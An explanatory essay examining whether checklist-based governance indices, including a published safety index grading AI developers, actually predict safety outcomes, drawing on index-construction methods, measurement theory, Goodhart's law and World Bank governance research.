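# Do checklist indices of safety governance predict safety outcomes?

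## How governance indices turn safety practices into a score

A governance index combines many separate judgements about an organisation's rules and practices into a single score or grade. Countries, listed companies and hospitals have had such scores for decades. More recently, several groups have begun publishing them for the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine developers. In its July 2026 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

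Each company's grade is the average of seven reviewers' judgments of its practices. A company with a C+ may be less likely to cause harm than one with an F, and readers will probably assume so, but the grades do not establish it. Testing whether companies with better grades cause less harm requires counting the harm separately, after the grades are given.

### From a list of items to a rank

The standard manual for building scores of this kind is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A composite indicator is an index that combines many measures into one. The manual focuses on country rankings and sets out ten steps. The essential steps for a safety index are choosing items, gathering evidence, scoring, weighting, adding up and ranking.

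A checklist item is one criterion that a scorer marks as met, unmet or partly met, such as "the company has a written whistleblowing policy". The OECD advises index builders to define the concept first and then pick items that fit it, whether or not the data are easy to get. It acknowledges that the choice can be quite subjective, since there may be no single definitive set of items. A common fault is to mix inputs with results. For example, an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products no longer measures innovation performance, because a country can raise its score just by spending more.

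The scorer then needs evidence, which always has gaps. If a company publishes nothing about how it protects its models from theft, the scorer can enter a zero, drop the item, or estimate a value, and each choice rests on a guess about why the company is silent. A zero is roughly right if companies keep quiet where their practice is poor, but it penalises prudence if they keep quiet because security details help attackers. The OECD gives the similar example of high-income households, which are less likely to report their income, and notes that no statistical test can show from the data alone whether values are missing for this kind of reason.

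Scoring puts every item on a common scale, often "fully achieved", "partly achieved" and "not achieved". This is convenient but loses a lot of detail. A developer that sends one model in ten to outside testers and another that sends nine in ten may both be scored "partly achieved".

Weights determine how much each item counts toward the score. The OECD says that, whatever the method, "weights are essentially value judgements". Equal weights are value judgements too. If an index has ten items on transparency and four on internal oversight, weighting every item equally makes transparency count two and a half times as much as oversight, even if nobody intended that. Overlapping items have a similar effect. In an index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, so including both may count nearly the same thing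 twice.

Builders can ask experts to divide a fixed budget of points among the items, though the OECD considers this method best for no more than ten or twelve items. They can also derive weights from the correlations among the items, but those correlations need not reflect how much each item matters to what the index is supposed to measure. Gross domestic product has a much firmer basis because economists weight goods by their relative prices, whereas the items in a safety index have no prices. The natural weight for an item would be the amount of harm the practice prevents, but anyone who knew that for every item would already know most of what they need to tell whether the total predicts harm.

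An index usually calculates a total by multiplying each item's score by its weight and summing the products. Ranking then sorts the totals and discards the distances between them, so the ranks don't show whether one point or forty separates first place from second.

### A ranking that flips

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate how much an overall score can depend on the weights. Alder is strong on written policy and Birch on technical work. Each company scores 1 for an item it meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets, and 0 for one it does not meet.

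| Checklist item | Alder | Birch | Equal weights | Technical weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk policy | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Whistleblowing policy | 1 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Outside testing before release | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 40% |
| Protection of models against theft | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 40% |

With equal weights, Alder gets 25 + 25 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 75 points out of 100, and Birch gets 12.5 + 0 + 25 + 25 = 62.5. With the technical weights, Alder gets 10 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 60 and Birch gets 5 + 0 + 40 + 40 = 85, although neither company has changed its practices. If the weight within each pair of items stays evenly split, Alder leads when the written policies carry more than 40% of the total weight, the two companies tie at 40%, and Birch leads below that.

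Changing the weights can reverse the order of two companies only if each scores higher than the other on at least one item. If Alder had matched or beaten Birch on all four items, no set of weights could have put Birch ahead. Reversals are therefore more of a concern for companies ranked close together than for a company that does nearly everything on the list and one that does almost nothing.

A company's rank also depends on how the builder combines the item scores. In a weighted sum, a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, so Birch's good testing offsets its missing whistleblowing policy. A builder could instead use a geometric rule, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Birch's single zero then makes its total zero, and Alder ranks higher, with about 57 points, even under the technical weights. The right rule depends on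 whether good testing can make up for staff who are afraid to speak up, which is a question about how accidents happen. The OECD recommends that builders rerun an index under different weights, items and rules and publish the range of results. This shows whether a rank depends on the builder's choices, but not whether it is related to safety.

### Where the judgements come from

Item scores come from three main sources: documents that a scorer checks against a list, expert grades, and surveys of how people perceive an organisation.

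For AI developers the document that matters most is the safety framework, in which a company says how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Companies use various names for it, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga and colleagues describe four usual parts:

- Risk identification sets out the ways in which a system could lead to catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and the point at which the risk would become unacceptable.
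- Risk assessment says which tests the company will run to find out whether a model has the dangerous capabilities in question.
- Risk mitigation ties safeguards to test results, and often includes a "red line" at which the company promises to pause.
- Risk governance covers who checks that the company keeps to all this.

By "catastrophic" Alaga and colleagues mean at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

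Safety frameworks now have some legal force. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, and a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, checked twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The project AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute have also scored frameworks.

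When an index scores documents, a second scorer can read the same page and dispute the mark, but both scorers see only what the company chose to write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Some checklists are not designed to measure safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, measures how much companies disclose about their main models, and as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, a model can perform well while its maker discloses little, or the reverse. A company that knows the checklist can also write its policy to fit. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

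Experts can consider things that a checklist omits, such as management's habit of overriding a sound policy. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect expert grades on their rubric of seven criteria. Outside researchers can grade a safety framework in a survey. They can also follow the survey with a workshop where they discuss their reasons, and then revise their grades, which is the Delphi method. Or an auditor can grade the framework with access to confidential information and key staff, the only one of the three methods that gives the grader more than the published text.

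Perception surveys go to people who live with the rules. A hospital survey might ask nurses whether they would report a colleague's mistake, which a policy document cannot show. But recent events can influence the answers. Nurses on a ward that has just had a fatal error may rate its safety rules lower than they did a month earlier, although the rules have not changed. The score then partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict. Questionnaires in which a company reports on its own procedures instead give a scorer evidence to judge, much as documents do, and their reliability depends on the company's candour.

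### Structure, process and outcome

A scheme from health care that carries over well to other fields sorts measures of quality into structure (what an organisation has), process (what it does) and outcome (what happens to people). Avedis Donabedian, a physician and researcher, introduced it in a 1966 article in *The Milbank Quarterly*, according to the retrospective *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, lists the ratio of staff to patients as a measure of structure, the percentage of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested as a measure of process, and the percentage of patients who died as a result of surgery as a measure of outcome.

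For an AI developer, structure would include a safety team or a board committee on risk. Process would include the share of new models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Outcomes would be breaches, injuries, or cases in which a model acted outside its authority. Governance indices consist mostly of practice measures, which cover structure and process and record what an organisation says or does to be safe.

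It is hard to grade companies fairly on outcomes alone. AHRQ explains that many causes of a health outcome lie outside the provider's control. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths, so analysts correct for such differences statistically, but these risk adjustment methods are still imperfect. Donabedian gave another reason in a 1988 article quoted by Healthcare Economist: an outcome reflects everything that contributed to it, so finding out what went wrong requires examining the process. Waiting for outcomes is also a problem for AI because, as Stelling and colleagues note, some of the harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from accidents as aviation did.

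There is a decent case for measuring practices that have been shown to be connected to outcomes. According to AHRQ's summary of his work, Donabedian had in mind elements of structure and process "with proven connections to key outcomes of interest". Alaga and colleagues concede that, for safety frameworks, scientific evidence that the measures work will often not exist yet.

### What a test of a score needs

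Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome measured later and separately. For example, an analyst could take hospitals' safety grades from January, count infections after surgery from February to December, and see whether the hospitals with better grades had fewer infections. The outcome has to be measured separately because if graders mark a hospital down for an outbreak and the analyst then counts the same outbreak as an outcome, the grade will seem to predict an event it already reflected. Predictive validity also comes in degrees. A score can separate the best organisations from the worst and still be useless for choosing between two in the middle.

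Reliability is how far repeated or independent scoring of the same organisation gives the same result. If two reviewers read the same safety framework and one gives it a B and the other a D, the grade depends heavily on the reviewer. Alaga and colleagues expect some disagreement between reviewers using their own rubric, because many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a score measures safety, since reviewers could also agree perfectly on how many pages a framework has.

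Safety outcomes are also hard to compare, partly because incident counts depend on exposure, the amount of risky activity over which incidents are counted. Suppose one developer has twelve incidents in 60 million hours of agent use (work that an AI system does largely on its own) and another has three in 5 million. The first has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, 0.2 per million hours compared with 0.6. Comparing the two counts without the hours would mostly show which company is bigger.

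Detection bias, which makes organisations that look harder for incidents or disclose more of them appear to have more, is harder to correct. Suppose a company with close monitoring has ten incidents, finds nine and publishes all nine, while a company of the same size with hardly any monitoring has twenty but finds and publishes only two. The public record would show nine incidents against two. A good index would give the first company credit for its monitoring, so an analyst who checked the index against the public record would wrongly conclude that the better score went with the worse outcome.

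## What must hold for a score to track outcomes

A checklist item can reduce incidents only through several steps, each of which can fail on its own. Suppose an index includes the item "outside experts test every new model before release". The developer first writes this rule into its safety framework. Staff then have to follow it, even when a rival has just released a better model. The tests have to find dangerous behaviour that the developer would otherwise have missed, and the developer has to fix it. Finally, the smaller hazard has to show in the incident record, which also depends on luck and on how hard the developer looks for incidents.

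A scorer who reads only documents sees only the first step. Donabedian was sceptical of measures this far from the outcome. According to *Assessing Quality of Care in Pharmacy* (2018), he considered the structural components of health care the most indirect and unreliable indicators of its quality.

The later steps can be uncertain even when a scorer can see what staff do. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review of 36 studies, found conflicting conclusions among studies that used the same approach. One team reviewed case notes with a checklist and found lower mortality in hospitals that followed good care processes more closely, but another team using the same approach did not find this.

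### How correlations shrink along the chain

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Suppose that, with every stage scored so that higher means safer, the correlation is 0.5 between the rule on paper and what staff do, 0.5 between what staff do and the hazard, and 0.4 between the hazard and the incident record. These values are only illustrations. In the simplest model, the correlation between the written rule and the incident record is their product:

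r = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

The model assumes that each stage depends linearly on the one before it, that everything else affecting a stage is unrelated to the earlier stages, and that the rule affects incidents only through this chain. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the product of the correlations cannot exceed the smallest of them. Even if staff followed every written rule and their practice completely determined the hazard, the product here would be 0.4.

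A correlation of 0.10 is very hard to find in data. The number of organisations an analyst needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, with the usual 5% significance test, is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and the organisations are independent with roughly normal data. For r = 0.10 the answer is about 780. Doubling any one of the three links would raise the product to 0.20 and cut the number to about 190.

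AI developers are far fewer than that. With n organisations, the smallest correlation that counts as significant is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the cutoff from the t distribution, 2.365 for nine companies. This gives about 0.67. For comparison, the OECD illustrates a clear link between an index and an outcome with a technology index and national income per person, whose correlation is about 0.69. That would only just pass with nine cases.

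If the true correlation is 0.10, a test on nine companies will find a significant correlation about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no relationship. About a quarter of those significant results would have the wrong sign, and all of them would overstate the correlation's size more than sixfold. Failing to find a significant correlation among nine companies is therefore almost no evidence against an index.

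An index does have one advantage over a single item, because some of the noise in the items cancels out when a builder adds them up. For k items with equal weights and equal spread, each with correlation r to the outcome and ρ to one another, the correlation of the total with the outcome is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If twenty items each correlate 0.10 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their total correlates about 0.20 with the outcome. Adding more items of the same kind helps little, because the total's correlation cannot exceed 0.10 / √0.2, or about 0.22.

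Real organisations will break the model's assumptions, which can make the score predict incidents better or worse than the product suggests. Careful managers may write more policies and also prevent accidents in ways that no checklist covers. The score would then predict better, even if the written policies did nothing. An insurer who only wants a forecast could still use it, but it would mislead a regulator who expects to make careless companies safer by requiring the same policies. Detection bias makes the score predict worse, because an item such as "monitors all internal use of its models" raises the number of incidents a company finds.

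### When incidents are rare

Luck alone can make the last link weak. Suppose one company expects 0.2 serious incidents a year, or one every five years, and another expects 0.4. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents with an expected number λ is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The safer company then has an 82% chance of a year without incidents and the riskier one a 67% chance. Multiplying the two companies' probabilities for each pair of incident counts gives the chance of that pair.

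| Comparison of counts | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Safer company has fewer incidents | 28% | 73% |
| Tie | 59% | 12% |
| Safer company has more incidents | 13% | 15% |

In most one-year ties, neither company has an incident. When the yearly counts differ, the safer company has more incidents 31% of the time. Ten years of records help a lot, but mainly by breaking ties. The chance of ranking the two companies in the wrong order stays about the same. A significance test would need more than a century of records from each company to have an 80% chance of telling these two apart.

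The same arithmetic limits the last link in the chain. If companies' yearly rates have mean m and variance V, the correlation between a company's true rate and its count over T years is

√(TV / (TV + m))

If half of all companies are at 0.2 and half at 0.4, m is 0.3 and V is 0.01. One year of complete records then gives a correlation of 0.18, and ten years give 0.5. Reaching the 0.4 used in the chain above would take nearly six years of complete records. With a single year, the chain gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.045, and an analyst would need about 3,900 organisations.

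Workplace injuries are much more common than AI catastrophes, but their counts are still noisy. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, studied the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A company with one such injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. They also compared two hypothetical firms, one with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and the other with 24 in 6 million (a rate of 0.8), and the difference was not statistically significant.

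They then fitted models to 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies. Changes in the injury rate were 96–98% random, and past rates had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months of data. The Poisson model may understate the noise in AI incident data. Hallowell and colleagues treat injuries as independent, though they accept that one injury might make the next more or less likely. A single flaw in an AI model can cause incidents for many customers in the same week, and such clusters make counts noisier than independent incidents would.

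Analysts could instead count minor incidents, which are more common, but this works only if minor and serious incidents have the same causes. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the injury rate and deaths in data from ten companies. However, the trade magazine SHP's *SAFETY METRICS* points to research on a very large US mining dataset in which traditional injury measures did predict fatal events. Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement, since ten companies may have too few deaths for a real association to show.

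### Items that reflect a quality and items that make it up

An index builder also has to decide how the items relate to the thing the index is supposed to measure. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, sets out the main possibilities as equations. In a reflective model, one hidden quality η produces every item score y:

y = λη + ε

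Here λ is the strength of the connection and ε is error. If careful management leads a company to keep an incident log, train its staff and answer questions from reviewers, those three items reflect carefulness, and their scores should be correlated.

In a formative model the direction is reversed, and the items x contribute to the quality:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

The γs are the items' effects, and ζ stands for causes that the list leaves out. *Formative and Reflective Models* gives socioeconomic status as the standard example. Finishing college raises a person's status even if their income, occupation and neighbourhood stay the same. A third option, the composite, drops ζ and defines the score as a weighted sum of its items. Most published indices are composites, whatever their builders believe about the underlying quality.

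Whether an index is reflective or composite affects how much its weights matter. Reflective items are roughly interchangeable, so a builder can drop one or change its weight and still measure much the same thing, if less reliably. Kruasom notes that changing the items or weights in a composite changes the meaning of the score. For example, adding an item on model theft to an index of AI developers would change what the index measures.

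It also decides which statistical checks make sense. Cronbach's alpha, a common test of whether items agree with one another, is for standardised items

α = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

An expert panel cited in *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* agreed that internal consistency statistics of this kind can be interpreted only for reflective items. Its example of a formative scale is a list of stressful events. Losing a job and a death in the family both add to stress, but there is no reason to expect the same people to experience both. Deleting items from such a scale because they do not correlate would remove parts of what it is meant to measure. According to Southern Illinois University's guidance on scales, scoring the same organisation twice and comparing the results is a valid check for both reflective and formative scales.

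A high alpha is not evidence of predictive validity either. The twenty items above, which correlate at 0.2 with one another, have an alpha of 0.83, which most researchers would accept, but their total correlates at only 0.20 with incidents. Items may also correlate because of the graders, since a reviewer who thinks well of a company may give it the benefit of the doubt on every item.

Safety indices look mainly formative, because a whistleblowing policy and protection against theft do different jobs, and a company can have one without the other. The OECD manual is not much help here, because it leaves the relationship between "cause" and "effect" indicators to future editions.

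Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, rejects formative measurement altogether, arguing that it depends on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are difficult to defend. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) take a less drastic view, but hold that nobody can justify a formative construct without considering the outcomes it is meant to explain. For a safety index, this means that internal statistics can never replace comparing its scores with incidents.

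Weights chosen to fit past incidents are evidence that an index predicts outcomes only if they also work for other organisations or in later years. The OECD points out that an analyst can maximise or minimise the correlation between an index and an outcome by picking suitable weights, and suggests trying 10,000 random sets to see how much the correlation varies. Nine companies are too few to fit weights reliably. If an index has at least eight items and weights can be negative, an analyst can almost always find weights that reproduce any set of nine incident counts exactly, even random ones.

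### How an average hides a fatal gap

Averaging lets strong items offset weak ones, as Birch's testing score offset its missing whistleblowing policy. In an OECD example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four items and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although conditions in the two countries are very different. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

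A gap is even easier to miss in a checklist with many items. Suppose an index has twenty equally weighted items, and a developer meets all of them except protecting its models against theft. The developer scores 95 out of 100. If thieves take a model and remove its safeguards, the developer's usage policies and monitoring no longer limit what the model does, and most of the 95 points are for measures that the theft has bypassed.

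Whether a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another depends on how harm happens. If an attacker has to get past several safeguards in a row, a good one can cover for a bad one. If each fault causes its own accidents, adding up the risks is also reasonable, as long as the weights match the risks. But if an attacker can choose where to strike, the weakest point matters most, and an average score may be badly misleading. Faults can also make each other worse. The OECD cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects.

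The rule for combining items also affects which items companies have an incentive to improve. In the OECD's example, the first country can raise its geometric score by 19% by improving one of its low items by a single point, while the second gains only 4% from the same improvement. Under simple averaging, a point on any item raises the score by the same amount, so a company has no more incentive to fix a weak item than to improve a strong one. But under the geometric rule, a zero on even a trivial item makes the whole score zero, as Birch's did. An index builder can avoid this by setting a minimum for the few items whose failure could be fatal and averaging the rest.

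### Goodhart's law and cheap items

Companies also react to being scored. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. In a 1997 article on how Britain evaluated its universities, Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Beck (2021), in *The demise of Doing Business*, applies this to a World Bank ranking that governments could climb by rewriting laws.

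The law can apply to a safety index even if no company lies, because companies choose which items to improve. A company that wants a better score will start with the items that add the most points for the least money and trouble. A lawyer can write a whistleblowing policy in a few days, while changing how managers treat people who complain may take years.

Suppose half of all companies are careful and half are careless. Before anyone publishes scores, 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones have a whistleblowing policy, so a company with a policy has an 80% chance of being careful. Then an index starts giving points for the policy, and soon all of the careful companies and 90% of the careless ones have one. A company with a policy now has only a 53% chance of being careful, and the correlation between having a policy and being careful has dropped from 0.60 to 0.23. Lacking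 a policy still shows that a company is careless, but only 5% of all companies lack one. Once they adopt it too, the policy no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The simplest, the regressional form, occurs even if no one reacts to the measure. A coach who picks basketball players only by height will get a team whose skill is less exceptional than its height, because the two are imperfectly related. In the extremal form, strong pressure on the measure pushes cases outside the range where its relationship to the goal held. The spread of easy-to-adopt policies is closer to the other two forms, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the causal form occurs when changing the measure fails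 to change the goal because the measure never caused the goal, and the adversarial form occurs when people game the measure.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal (the tails of the gap's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails favour the strong form. Raising a safety index score could reduce safety if staff spent so much time documenting safeguards that they had too little left for testing them.

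A practice on the checklist can reduce accidents even when it no longer helps rank developers. If outside testing prevents accidents and every developer adopts it, accidents fall everywhere. But every developer then gets the same score on that item, so the item can't correlate with differences in their accident rates.

### Why costly items can stay informative

The objection to items that are easy to satisfy does not apply to every item. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence developed a theory of signalling to explain how education can inform employers about job applicants. In this theory, an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is harder for those who lack that quality.

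For instance, an item might require a company to let outside auditors inspect its work and publish what they find. Suppose the audit costs any company $2 million. A careful company has little to hide, so that is its whole cost. A careless one also expects to spend $10 million on repairs and lost sales after the report, which brings its cost to $12 million. If a good mark on this item is worth $5 million to a company, only the careful one will agree to the audit, and readers can infer from the mark that the company is careful. In general, the item separates the two types when

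cost to a careful company < value of the mark < cost to a careless company

The published audit meets this condition because how much it hurts a company depends on what the auditors find. Writing a policy takes both companies about the same effort, so having one cannot distinguish them for long.

The audit also separates the two companies only while the mark isn't worth too much. If governments began to award large contracts based on the index and the mark became worth $20 million, the careless company would agree to the audit too. It might then carry out the repairs, which would be a real improvement, or look for a lenient auditor. A lenient auditor would bring its cost down towards that of the careful company, and the audit, like the whistleblowing policy, would no longer distinguish between them.

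Costs can also differ for reasons unrelated to care. A $2 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue and a serious one for a small company, so a small careful developer may refuse it while a large careless one accepts. The item would then partly measure wealth. It can separate careful developers from careless ones only if carelessness itself makes the audit more expensive and the scorer confirms that the audit took place, because claiming to have had one costs almost nothing.

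## Governance indicators and growth across countries

Economists have compared countries' governance scores with economic outcomes since the 1980s, and they have far more cases than anyone who studies AI developers. Their usual outcome measure is growth in income per person. Growth is not a safety outcome, but economists are similarly asking whether countries with better scores do better afterwards.

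### How the Worldwide Governance Indicators work

The World Bank has published the Worldwide Governance Indicators since 1999, and they now cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, set out the method. Each economy gets a score on six dimensions:

- Voice and accountability is about whether citizens can choose their government and hold it to account.
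- Political stability is about the risk that someone overturns the government by force or unconstitutional means.
- Government effectiveness covers public services, the civil service and the quality of policy.
- Regulatory quality covers rules that help private business develop.
- Rule of law covers contracts, property rights, police, courts and crime.
- Control of corruption is about the use of public power for private gain.

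The World Bank does not add the six governance dimensions into a total score. Many sources contribute to more than one dimension, so some of the correlation between dimensions comes from shared data.

All the data are perceptions. Fourteen of the 35 sources are surveys of households or firms, and the other 21 are expert assessments from development banks, nonprofits, universities and companies that sell risk ratings. Jiang and colleagues argue that people act on their perceptions, so someone who expects the police to do nothing may not report a crime. Corruption also leaves few records, and a government can't easily improve its score by rewriting a law on a checklist. But Jiang and colleagues accept that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions.

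To combine the sources, the Bank rescales every question to run from 0 to 1 and averages the questions that a source asks about each dimension. It then treats each source as a noisy reading of a hidden quantity:

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is a source's score for a country, g is the country's true governance and ε is the source's error. The terms α and β adjust for sources that mark generously or bunch their marks together. A source whose error has a small variance σ² gets more weight, and the uncertainty of the final estimate is

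SD = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σ²)

where the sum runs over all the sources that cover the country. The published margin of error is 1.64 SD in each direction, which should contain the true value 90% of the time if the model is right. For example, suppose the error in every source varies as much as governance itself varies between countries, so that σ² is 1. A country with three sources then has a margin of ±0.82, on a scale from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. With fifteen sources the margin is ±0.41.

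Because of these margins, only a little over 60% of country pairs had significantly different scores in 2024. Changes over time are even harder to detect. Between 2004 and 2024, about 7% of economies improved and 6% declined under a strict test that requires the margins of error for the two years not to overlap. The other 87% showed no clear change. Jiang and colleagues say that the indicators are not designed to evaluate particular reforms.

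The scores change little when the Bank drops any one source (correlations of 0.96 or more with the originals) or weights the sources equally (at least 0.97). But the model infers precision from agreement between sources, so it can't detect errors they share. If analysts at several firms all overrate a fast-growing country, their ratings will agree, and the model will overestimate their precision. The Bank leaves out expert ratings that explicitly draw on existing sources, but the remaining experts may still rely on the same news reports.

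### What changed in December 2025

The Bank revised the method in December 2025 and recalculated every score back to 1996. Under stricter rules for choosing sources, it removed three sources and added three household surveys. Two of the removed sources came from single national governments, and the third was not designed for comparing countries. The Bank also reviewed which of the more than 400 questions belong to which dimension, and a question can now count towards two dimensions.

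Earlier versions fixed the world average at zero every year, so the scores could not show governance improving worldwide. In the new model, the average can change. The model also adds a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents an imaginary country with the worst possible mark on every globally representative source and 100 represents one with the best.

The Bank also removed 27 political indicators, some because they were vague or outside a government's control and others because research had found only weak links to economic outcomes. For example, it kept press freedom but dropped freedom of assembly. Choosing indicators by their known links to development makes a later correlation with development partly circular, much like testing a set of weights on the incidents used to choose them. The effect is probably small, because on the two dimensions most affected, scores with the removed indicators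 correlate at 0.99 with scores without them.

### Income now and growth later

Countries with better governance scores are usually richer. Han, Khan and Zhuang (2014), in *Do Governance Indicators Explain Development Performance?*, measured this using 1998 scores for about 180 countries. Income per person and a marker for oil-rich countries together accounted for 45% of the variation in political stability and 72% of the variation in government effectiveness.

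Countries with better governance tend to be richer. That could mean that good governance makes countries rich, that rich countries can afford good governance, or that something else produces both. Kaufmann and Kraay (2002), in *Growth without governance*, tried to separate the effect of governance on income from the effect of income on governance, using scores for 175 countries in 2000–01. They concluded that better governance strongly raises income, while higher income has a weak and even negative effect on governance. Kaufmann and Kraay (2003), in *Governance and Growth*, inferred that governments cannot rely on growth to improve their institutions. One possible reason is that elites who profit from weak rules resist changing them even as the country gets richer.

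One correlation cannot give the sizes of two effects, so their answer depends on the assumptions they used to separate the two. *Governance and Growth* (Knack, 2002) reports that Chong and Calderón reached a different answer, finding significant effects in both directions.

Predicting later growth is a harder test than matching current income. Knack and Keefer (1995) made the best-known early attempt in *Institutions and Economic Performance*, which compared growth from 1974 to 1989 with ratings that two companies sold to international investors. The ratings covered problems such as corruption and the risk that a government would seize property. The regressions controlled for income in 1970, school enrolment, government consumption and price distortions.

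In the larger sample of 97 countries, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.2 percentage points more growth a year. That is roughly the gap between Honduras and Costa Rica, and over fifteen years it would leave a country about 20% richer than it would otherwise be. Adding the ratings to the regression raised the share of variation in growth it explained from 20% to 29%.

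The timing weakens this result as a test of prediction. Nearly all the ratings in the larger sample date from 1982, so the raters had already seen about half of the growth the ratings were supposed to explain. The other company's ratings mostly date from 1972, before the growth began, but they cover only 46 countries. These ratings predicted growth on their own, but the relationship was not significant once the regression also included coups and assassinations.

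Knack's review has the same problem. He extended the growth period to 1980–99 and found that a rating 7 points higher was associated with over 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. But he averaged the ratings over 1982–97, nearly the same period. He also acknowledges that experts may assume corruption can't be too bad in a country that is growing quickly.

Han and colleagues made the order of events clearer by measuring governance at the start of the growth period. They classed a country as having a governance "surplus" if its 1998 score was clearly above what its income would predict, and a "deficit" if it was clearly below. They then compared average growth in income per person from 1998 to 2011.

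| Dimension in 1998 | World, deficit | World, surplus | Developing Asia, deficit | Developing Asia, surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability | 2.65% | 2.42% | 4.57% | 2.71% |
| Political stability | 2.61% | 2.51% | 3.78% | 3.52% |
| Government effectiveness | 2.20% | 2.59% | 2.61% | 4.53% |
| Regulatory quality | 2.64% | 2.61% | 2.99% | 4.85% |
| Rule of law | 2.60% | 2.29% | 3.33% | 3.65% |
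| Control of corruption | 2.42% | 2.69% | 2.94% | 4.94% |

Worldwide, surplus countries grew faster on only two of the six dimensions, and none of the differences was significant. The headline results come from particular regions. In developing Asia, countries with a surplus in government effectiveness or control of corruption grew about 2 percentage points faster a year. In the Middle East and North Africa, countries with a surplus in political stability grew 2.5 points faster.

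These regional results deserve some caution because only seven of Han and colleagues' 41 comparisons between surplus and deficit countries were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about four. One of the seven was the opposite of what they expected, since Asian countries with a deficit in voice and accountability grew faster. In a second analysis, which followed countries from year to year, they found that better governance was associated with higher income after controlling for past income. But the effect was smaller in Asia than elsewhere (0.15 compared with 0.25), although some of the strongest results in the first analysis were for Asia.

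The wider literature on corruption is similarly mixed. *Whither Corruption?* (Campos, Dimova and Saleh, 2010) collected published estimates of corruption's effect on growth. More than 60% were not statistically significant, and about 6% implied that more corrupt countries grew faster.

### The dispute over perceptions

Kurtz and Schrank argued in an article on growth, and later in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, that the Worldwide Governance Indicators are not sound measures. In *Growth and Governance*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), who helped produce the indicators, replied to the earlier article.

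One objection was that people may rate a government highly because the economy has just done well, which is known as a halo effect. Kurtz and Schrank regressed government effectiveness on growth over the previous two years, controlling for income, education and population, and found that faster recent growth was associated with higher scores. Kaufmann and colleagues reproduced this result when they ran the regression for all six governance dimensions in seven years. Recent growth had a significant positive coefficient in 32 of the 42 regressions.

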